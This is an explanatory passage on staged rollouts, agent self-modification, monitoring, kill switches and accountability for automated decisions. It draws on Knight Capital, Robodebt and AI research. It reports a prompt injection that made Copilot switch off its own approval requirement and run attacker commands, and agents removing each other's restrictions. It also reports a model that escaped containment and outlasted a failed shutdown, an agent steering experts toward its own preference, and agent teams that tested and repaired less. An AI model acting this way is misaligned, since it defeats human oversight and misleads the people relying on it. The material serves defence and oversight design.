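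Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most configuration changes now go out in stages and are reversed automatically if the network's health declines. If software can't read a new file, it keeps the old one. Updates to Workers, a service that runs customers' programs, reach free customers first. The Workers deployment process ran more than 50 times in one week, so staged changes can still be frequent. Cloudflare, assessing its own repairs, says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

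### Faults that a small first stage misses

Rare faults can easily get through a small first stage. If a fault affects one action in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 actions has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. This hardly matters if each case costs $10, because the expected loss over all 100,000 actions is about $100. But if each case destroys a customer's records and costs $50,000, the expected loss is $500,000. Hard limits and approvals are better protection against rare, severe harm because they don't depend on anyone having seen it before.

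Some harms take time to appear. An advertiser who raises a target for a week may get more sales, then find out a month later that the extra customers returned most of what they bought. To catch this, the first stage has to last longer than customers usually take to return a purchase. If that would take too long, the advertiser can widen the change slowly and limit total spending with the new target to an amount it can afford to lose.

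A trial can also miss a fault if it uses the wrong measure. If a tag counts each sale twice, a bad target will look just as good in a trial on 1% of auctions as it would on all of them. At Two Sigma, a trial judged by total profit might well have favoured the altered parameters, while checking the correlation between models would have exposed them. Whoever reviews a change should choose the measures before the trial starts, and include at least one from records that the changed system doesn't produce.

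When the options desk introduces a new volatility estimate in stages, it is safer to limit the first stage by the number of contracts traded under the estimate than by the percentage of quotes that use it. If the estimate is wrong, other traders will seek out those quotes, so 1% of the desk's quotes may account for much more than 1% of its trades.

### Agents that change their own settings

A coding agent typically reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. It may also have a memory (notes it wrote in earlier sessions) and a list of commands it can run without asking. These settings are often ordinary text files, and editing text files is most of what a coding agent does.

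In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text hidden in a project's code could make GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, switch off its own approval requirement and then run any command an attacker wanted. Copilot could edit files in the project without approval, and one of those files contained the setting that controlled approvals. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month. Rehberger then described how one coding agent could rewrite the configuration of another agent on the same computer, so that two agents could remove each other's restrictions. These demonstrations by a researcher show that such attacks were possible, but not how often anyone carried them out.

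One session's mistake can spread to others through shared memory, even without an attacker. Suppose an agent runs the tests for a billing program while the network is down. The tests fail, and the agent writes in its memory, "Billing tests are unreliable." If the company runs 40 sessions a day from the same memory, all 40 will start with that note, and some will ignore real failures. The mistake would be hard to find because each session behaves sensibly given what it has read.

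Requiring approval for every note would cause the same fatigue as permission requests, and agents work better when they remember useful facts. The amount of control should depend on what the change can affect.

| What the agent wants to change | Who decides | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for the current task | The agent | At once, and software deletes them when the task ends |
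| Facts remembered between tasks | The agent | At once, with a source and date, and they expire after 30 days unless a person renews them |
| Its own standing instructions | A person, after the agent proposes new wording | In a few sessions first |
| Its own permissions, spending limits or monitoring | The person who holds that limit | Through a system the agent cannot edit |
| Another agent's instructions or permissions | Whoever would decide if that agent had asked | In a few sessions first, and never with more access than the first agent has |

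The second row is the weakest. The note "Billing tests are unreliable" is written as a fact but works as an instruction to ignore the tests, and software can't always tell facts from instructions. A person should read the new notes in one batch each week and look for any that would make an agent check less or do more on its own. This is probably a better use of attention than individual approvals, because a note that will guide hundreds of sessions is more like a plan, and people read plans critically.

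A coordinating agent still needs to write briefs for its sub-agents, and it can do so freely within its own instructions. But if it changes the standing instructions of 30 agents, the reviewer should judge the change by the combined work of all 30.

### Who proposes, who reviews and how to go back

Anyone, including an agent, can propose a change. The proposal should give the old value, the new value, the reason, the expected effect and the number of derived actions that depend on the setting.

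The reviewer should understand the setting, have the authority to refuse, and gain nothing from the change. An agent built from the same model as the proposer shouldn't be the only reviewer, but it can screen proposals. Cloudflare uses AI to check code against its engineering rules and sends any possible breach to a person for additional review.

Some changes to a setting don't need a review. If a trader had to wait for a colleague to review every change to the volatility gap, the trader's prices would soon be out of date. The desk could let the trader move the gap by up to one point alone and require a second person to review anything larger. The software should measure the one-point limit from the last reviewed value. Otherwise, the trader could move the gap by five points without review, one point at a time.

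The log should record who proposed, reviewed and applied each change, with the old and new values and the results of each stage. Nobody who can change the settings should be able to edit the log. A separate program should also compare the live settings with the approved ones, every hour if one setting affects many actions, and report any difference to someone other than the person who made the change. At Two Sigma, this comparison could have revealed the first altered parameter within a day if someone had recorded the approved values. It also catches incomplete changes, like the faulty deployment behind Knight Capital's losses.

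To reverse a change, staff need the last good value ready to use. Anyone on duty should be able to restore it everywhere without prior approval, since the firm has already used it. A new value written in a hurry is untested, so it should go through the stages again. Restoring an old value also takes practice. On November 18, Cloudflare's engineers began to focus on restoring an earlier file at 13:37 and had it working across the network at 14:30. The company has since created emergency access routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff rehearsed using them in April 2026.

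Restoring the setting doesn't undo the actions software has already taken based on it. If the record of each action includes the version of the setting it used, staff can list every trade, payment or edit made under the faulty version and decide what to repair. For the agent with the billing note, they would delete the note, find the sessions that read it, and rerun the billing tests on any code those sessions changed. They would also need to check the notes those sessions wrote, because some may repeat the mistake in other words.

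## How to notice a bad setting and stop the system

Restoring the last good value limits the damage from a bad setting, but someone has to notice the problem first. The software that turns settings into actions can break even when every setting is correct. This happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

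On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. It lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.

Power Peg was part of Knight's order router, the program that splits parent orders into child orders and sends them to exchanges. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.

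In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. Orders for the program carried a flag that told the router which code to run. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, old code it planned to delete at the same time. From July 27 it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had Power Peg, and the new orders would switch it on. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

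On August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for customers who already had their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but didn't pass that information to the router. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

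When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitor didn't display limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also sent no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. Disconnecting it would have been safe even before anyone understood the fault. Instead, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Going back to an earlier version is usually a good response, as it was for Cloudflare, but the old version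 has to work with whatever else has changed since.

A technician made a mistake, and managers had neglected the firm's controls, but nobody had made a bad trading decision. The customers wanted the shares they had ordered. A person who carefully approved all 212 orders would have found nothing wrong with them, because the fault was in the system that carried them out.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its desks kept using the test data to produce live quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system but didn't consider whether other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure.

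### Compare what leaves with what entered

The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The running total of child orders described earlier would have been enough to catch the fault. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so the eleventh trade for a 1,000-share order would have pushed the running total above the order's size. At that morning's average pace of seven trades a second for each customer order, the check could have stopped the router within two seconds.

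No person could have responded that quickly, so the comparison has to stop the system automatically. It should use a count kept separately from the program it checks, and run at the last point before actions leave the firm. Knight checked for bad orders in several systems that orders passed through before the router, but the router itself created the excess orders.

The same rule works outside trading. An advertiser can compare the platform's charges with the budget it entered and pause the campaign if the charges are higher. If a manager has approved a list of 40 software subscriptions to cancel, the gateway between the agents and the suppliers can block any other cancellation.

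Sometimes the input doesn't determine the amount of output. Repairing a program might reasonably take 20 edits or 200, so a firm could pause the work at five times the usual number and accept an occasional false alarm.

A wrong volatility estimate would pass all of these comparisons. If the estimate is two points too high, the software still trades exactly the contracts it quoted, so the quantities match. To notice a bad setting, someone has to check the results of the actions.

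### What random checks can find

Nobody can inspect every result, but a random sample is often enough. If a share p of all actions is faulty, the chance that n random checks find no fault is

(1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, which agrees with the earlier 3/n rule. If 300 checks find no fault, we can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. Almost 300 of 30,000 commands could still be faulty. This may be acceptable if each fault costs $10 to repair, but not if one of them could delete a customer database.

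Errors caused by a shared setting are much easier to find because they show up in many actions. If a wrong setting causes a visible fault in 10% of actions, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty action. That number is practically the same whether the setting drives 5,000 actions or 5 million, so the share of actions that people need to check falls as the total grows. If the checker recognises only half of the faults, it takes 59 checks to have the same chance of noticing one.

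The share of actions a person checks determines how much damage a bad setting does before anyone notices. Suppose a person checks one in every 100 actions as they happen, and the setting causes a fault in 10% of actions. The person will need ten checks on average to find a fault, and by then the agents will have taken about 1,000 actions. Checking one in 50 would cut this to about 500.

The actions to check must be chosen at random, because the 29 most recent may all come from the same task, and a fault in phone sales won't appear in a sample of desktop sales. If a firm knows that its actions fall into different groups, it should sample each group.

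Sampling won't reveal the error if the checker uses the same wrong measure as the system, such as the online shop's out-of-date exchange rate. The checker therefore needs evidence from outside the system, such as bank statements, customer complaints or prices from another dealer.

### Getting from an alert to a stop

Knight's staff received 97 emails and Citigroup's covering desk received hundreds of alerts, but none of these messages led anyone to stop the orders. An alert should show the current value next to its limit and go to someone on duty who has the power to stop the system. The firm also has to decide what happens if that person is unsure.

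According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI expects staff on some of its research to pause an activity when they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models.

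The right deadline depends on how fast losses build up:

longest wait = largest tolerable loss ÷ loss per minute

If the options desk is losing $2,000 a minute and can bear a loss of $200,000, it has 100 minutes to investigate. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so if it could have tolerated a loss of $5 million, it would have had 30 seconds. A firm needs an automatic stop when the time available is shorter than the time a person needs to read and understand an alert.

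Automatic stops can fail too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. Whoever acknowledges an alert should also confirm that the system has stopped, and the firm should regularly test the automatic stop by triggering it.

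### What it costs to stop

People often hesitate to stop a system because the cost is immediate and they may turn out to be wrong. A rough estimate helps. Suppose the options desk suspects that its volatility estimate is two points off and needs 20 minutes to find out. If the estimate is wrong and trading continues, the desk loses $40,000. If the estimate is right and the desk has paused, it gives up perhaps $5,000 in profit. Let q be the chance that the estimate is wrong. Pausing costs less if

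q × $40,000 > (1 − q) × $5,000

This holds whenever q is above one in nine. The trader should therefore pause even while believing the estimate is probably right. If clients would leave after an interruption, the desk should add that loss to the $5,000, which raises the threshold.

"Stop" can mean three things. Pausing holds new actions but keeps the work ready to resume. Stopping ends the work. Reversing undoes actions the system has already taken, which is often only partly possible.

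| | Pause | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options desk | Withdraw quotes but keep managing the risk of existing positions | End quoting for the day and start closing positions | Trade out of the bad contracts at whatever the market now offers |
| Advertiser | Hold all bids for an hour | End the campaign | Ask the platform for a refund, since the clicks have already happened |
| Manager of agents | Let each agent finish its current step, then wait | End every session and withdraw the agents' credentials | Restore files from a backup, though nobody can unsend an email |

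On the options desk, a switch that halts everything could itself cause losses. The desk's software buys and sells shares to offset the risk of the desk's options. If the switch stops that trading too, a sudden move in the share price could cost more than the wrong estimate would. Knight had a similar problem after its orders stopped, because it still had to get out of billions of dollars of positions.

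Stopping an agent can leave its work half finished. If an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it, stopping halfway leaves 5,000 records in each place, and neither database is usable on its own. It is better to copy all the records, check the copy and only then delete the originals, so that the firm can stop the agent before the deletion without losing service.

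Software may report that an AI agent has stopped when it is still running. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a system that reviews what an agent is doing and can halt its conversation with the model. The review happens while the agent works, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and halting the conversation doesn't undo that action. There is no general way to resume a halted conversation. A record marked as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent's tools have stopped. For some types of request, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the conversation.

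OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions when work is blocked, and not to retry it automatically. They should keep the records and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It makes sense to let anyone on duty stop the system without asking, but to delay a restart until someone can explain what went wrong.

### A halt within 35 seconds

A kill switch is a control that stops all of a system's actions at once. By August 2026, US lawmakers were pushing harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

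OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes the company's central system for tracking every job in which a model produces output on its research computers. Once someone decides to pause or stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Model output also stops if Control Room breaks down, so a fault can't leave the models running with no working way to stop them, but a failure detected by mistake will interrupt useful research. OpenAI's monitoring can also stop a job without a person's decision if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

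Whether stopping in 35 seconds is fast depends on the work. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent about 300 messages in an average 35-second period. Knight made about 50,000 trades in that time and lost roughly $6 million, assuming its losses grew evenly. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the system. At Knight's rate, each 15 minutes of delay before that decision would have cost about $150 million, so a firm with a fast switch should put most of its remaining effort into deciding sooner.

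The switch also has to cover everything that can act. Stopping a model's output prevents it from issuing new commands, but a script it started earlier on another computer may keep running. A firm that uses agents should therefore be able to revoke their credentials and cancel their scheduled jobs from the same place.

### Whether people can still step in

The person responsible for stopping the system has to recognise a fault and know what to do next. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But after about half an hour, even motivated people can't pay proper attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, and they usually have to take over in unusual conditions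 that require more skill than normal.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The argument also applies to the options desk, where a trader who hasn't priced an option by hand for two years may not notice that a quote is 40 cents too high.

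Recent evidence from medicine supports this. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients in the two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

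People may also fail to build the skill at all. In an experiment Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran for Anthropic, published in 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those given an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one averaged 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. Some participants used the assistant to ask for explanations, and they did better.

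Supervision takes up a growing part of the working day. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. One engineer estimated that over 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code, though Claude's share of the company's code has risen a lot since the survey. The report describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it.

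More supervision time doesn't necessarily mean a closer look at each action. In the earlier example, one manager's 20 agents carried out 30,000 commands. If the manager spent eight hours supervising them, each agent would get 24 minutes and each command about one second. Nobody can understand the work at that speed, so the manager has to rely on plans, samples and comparisons, and needs enough skill to investigate when one of them looks wrong.

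Regular drills can maintain some of that skill and measure it. Every few months, the options desk could put a two-point volatility error into a test copy of its system without telling the trader when, then record how long the trader takes to notice and withdraw the quotes. If the trader takes 50 minutes on average, the desk can replace its two-hour guess in the cost table with that figure, though a trader who expects a drill will probably notice the error sooner than on an ordinary day. The trader should also price some options by hand before seeing the software's answer. This takes time from profitable work, which the desk can count as part of the cost of automation.

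### Teams of agents check less

People have very little time per action, but having agents watch one another may not make up for that. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in a team may check less than one agent working alone. They asked either a single Claude agent or a team of agents, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

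With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

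Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the records of each run. Teams tested the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, discovered less often that it missed patients, and tried less often to repair it when they did discover this. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

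Asking the agents to review each other's work, even specifically for safety problems, didn't reliably help. A group chat helped in some cases. It worked better to have the project manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by about 26 points. When the project manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone at the start, the gain was about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable of those tested.

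More cautious software gets a better score, since software that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but it would also treat an unacceptable number of patients who didn't have it. The researchers used the single agent as their benchmark for a sensible balance, and a hospital might prefer a different one. All the models came from Anthropic. The safety lead was another agent, so the study doesn't show what a human lead would have achieved.

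A manager with 20 agents can easily assign one to test their combined work on realistic cases and give it the authority to repair any part of that work. This agent should also be able to pause the other 19, which would then need the manager's approval to continue. Because the testing agent may miss the same errors as the others, the manager should choose some of the test cases and keep the correct answers where none of the agents can read them.

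## Which decisions must have a named person behind them

The safety lead on a team of agents can be another agent, because the job is to improve the software. But if that software later sends home a patient with untreated sepsis, the family will want someone to explain the decision, put it right and face the consequences of any negligence. An agent can write an explanation, but nobody can sue or dismiss it, and it has no medical licence to revoke.

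A firm may keep a decision with a person because the person decides better than the software, or because someone must be answerable even if the software decides better. Comparing the person's errors with the software's can test only the first reason. An answerable person doesn't have to make every choice. A medical director could answer for the decision to use the software and for the threshold at which it recommends treatment, while the software assesses each patient.

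### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The law based benefits on the income a person actually received each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. But the department's software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. If the averaged income was too high for the benefits the person had received, the software calculated a debt.

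Suppose someone has no job for the first half of the year and receives benefits, then earns A$26,000 in the second half and receives none. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of the first 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, even though the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages all year.

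The averaging rule was a single setting that drove a very large number of actions. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments in the first three tax years alone. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week by Christmas 2016, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment (Murphy, 2021), records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

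People chose this rule and had a warning about it. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved further work on the proposal and on the changes to the law it would need. Less than two weeks later, the draft for Cabinet said that no new law was necessary and didn't mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had apparently reversed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

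### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was only a reason to investigate. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. AUSPUBLAW's *Robodebt Illegality* (2018) puts the share of mismatches that led to debts at 7%. (Officers concentrated on the most suspicious files, so this doesn't mean that the other 93% of people owed nothing.)

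Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch, or the software raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. In Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, one recipient sums up the message as "Here's your debt; pay it or prove you don't owe it". Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Former recipients who had moved might never have seen the letter. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people to respond online.

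This reversed the legal position. Austaxpolicy explains that a federal court had ruled in 1984 that the agency bears the practical burden of proving a debt. Gathering evidence for hundreds of thousands of cases would have taken many officers, and most of the expected savings depended on doing without them.

In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so it had evidence that many would not respond. The commission concluded that 60% of the planned reviews could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Across all 866,857 cases, that would be about 520,000 debts. But managers counted even inaccurate debts as successes because they measured success by reviews completed and money saved.

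IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who said the report's basic message was that "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether that would have helped depends on what the person could do. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. An officer who had to follow the averaging rule could have approved every notice without preventing a single wrong debt. Before 2015, officers were a safeguard because they could obtain the evidence that the rule ignored.

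Appeals didn't fix the rule either. Murphy counts about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Each decision helped only one person. The government didn't change the rule or appeal to a court that could have settled its legality for everyone.

### Who paid and who answered

In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It then cancelled or refunded the debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the first payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individually assessed claims.

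RNZ (2025) reports total repayments and compensation of A$2.4 billion, which seems to include debts the government cancelled before collecting. The refunds and the two settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Money can't make up for all the harm, since the commission linked a number of suicides to the scheme.

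The government as a whole paid, but it took much longer to establish which individuals were responsible. In 2021, Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. The commission later made thousands of documents public, and the claimants added an accusation of misfeasance in public office against five senior officials. Misfeasance requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

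A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but many had already left and could not be penalised under it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials and agency heads. A bad setting can take years to discover, so the person responsible for it has to remain responsible after leaving the job.

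The commission also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. If officials had followed this rule in 2015, Cabinet would have seen the lawyers' warning. For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of the process, and publication of the rules and algorithms. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider a new legal framework and an auditing body.

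### What three laws require

Several laws already require a person somewhere in an automated process. Some apply to a setting, some to a single action and some to the whole system.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to single actions. It bars decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. European data protection authorities add that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token check isn't enough.

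In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German bank had refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

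A bank can't avoid Article 22, then, by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. But the ruling is about one customer's score, and doesn't require anyone to be responsible for the formula that produces millions of scores. In a case like Robodebt, Article 22 would cover each debt notice but not the decision to use income averaging.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law doesn't generally require those people to approve each output. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm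 a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone this to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with it. The listed uses include AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Robodebt would probably still have fallen outside the Act, despite the harm it did, because the Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote.

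US Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, also applies to the system. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. Certifying gives a named person a reason to ask questions before something goes wrong. The SEC found that Knight Capital's 2012 certification did not meet the requirement. But the chief executive signs only once a year and does not vouch for each day's volatility estimate.

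| Rule | What it applies to | Who is responsible | What that person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A single decision about someone | A reviewer who can change it | Reconsiders the decision when the person contests it |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system | Overseers chosen by the organisation that uses it | Understand, override and stop it |
| Rule 15c3-5 certification | The system of controls | The broker's chief executive | Certifies the controls once a year |

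None of the three requires a named person to answer for an individual setting, such as a rule for averaging income. An organisation that wants this has to arrange it itself.

### Control in name only

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no agreed definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly, with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The second, "tracing", requires that its results can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

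Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions. An options trader can meet both while software posts 2,400 quotes, provided that the quotes follow the trader's view of volatility and the trader understands how they do so. Robodebt failed on tracking because the software did not use the fact that mattered most under the law, how much a person earned in each fortnight. It also did badly on tracing, because some officials understood averaging but nobody accepted responsibility for whether it was lawful.

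Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, warned in a 2019 paper that when an organisation keeps a person near a technology but gives them little control over it, that person takes the blame for its failures. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how this can happen. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. To avoid false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, and the car had no system to alert the safety driver when it first detected an obstacle. The driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded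 guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

US investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The driver could have braked but had no control over the one-second delay.

Defenders of meaningful human control could reply that such an operator never had it. In principle, this answers Elish, who objects to oversight in name only. But organisations can claim to have meaningful human control without meeting its conditions, and a person whose name is on an approval is easy to blame afterwards. A signature can also be poor evidence of who shaped a decision, as with the agent that steered experts to its own preference 86% of the time.

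Software can also shield officials from blame. The Australian Academy of the Humanities argues that automated systems can let a bureaucracy blame the computer for its decision that a recipient owes money. In Arizona, blame fell on the person closest to the machine, but during Robodebt, the software made it hard for recipients to find anyone who would answer for the rule.

### Responsibility and the power to change a setting

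One reply to both problems is that whoever has the power to change a setting should be responsible for it. The safety driver would then be responsible for not watching the road, and Uber's managers for the one-second delay and for relying on a single bored person to make up for it. An employee who must apply an averaging rule would be responsible for copying a figure incorrectly, but not for the rule.

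If thirty people can edit the file that contains a setting, each can assume that someone else is checking the setting. The firm therefore has to name one owner and restrict the others' access.

People can also avoid responsibility by not finding out what they have the power to change. In criticizing Morrison, the commission said the earlier warning gave him, as minister, a duty to ask why the advice had changed. A named owner should likewise be responsible for what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

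Victims should not have to wait while courts work out what each official knew. Australia refunded the debts long before anyone had settled who was personally to blame. An organisation can compensate people for the harm its system causes whether or not any individual was at fault. If compensation depended on proving individual fault, the organisation could save money by making responsibility hard to trace.

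### The decisions AI companies should reserve

AI companies face the same question about the agents that help build their next models. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, call the gradual transfer of this work to AI "Handoff". They divide Handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. People have handed over decision-making least so far, and the researchers focus on "go/no-go" decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse.

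They want companies to disclose which of these decisions they reserve for people, and suggest that the US government draw up a standard list. It could include:

- starting an expensive training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening oversight of AI agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- approving, delaying or pausing work on safety grounds
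- retiring or replacing a model.

They also mention shutting down agents or training runs. Only the restart needs to be reserved for a named person, since software and anyone on duty should be able to stop a run.

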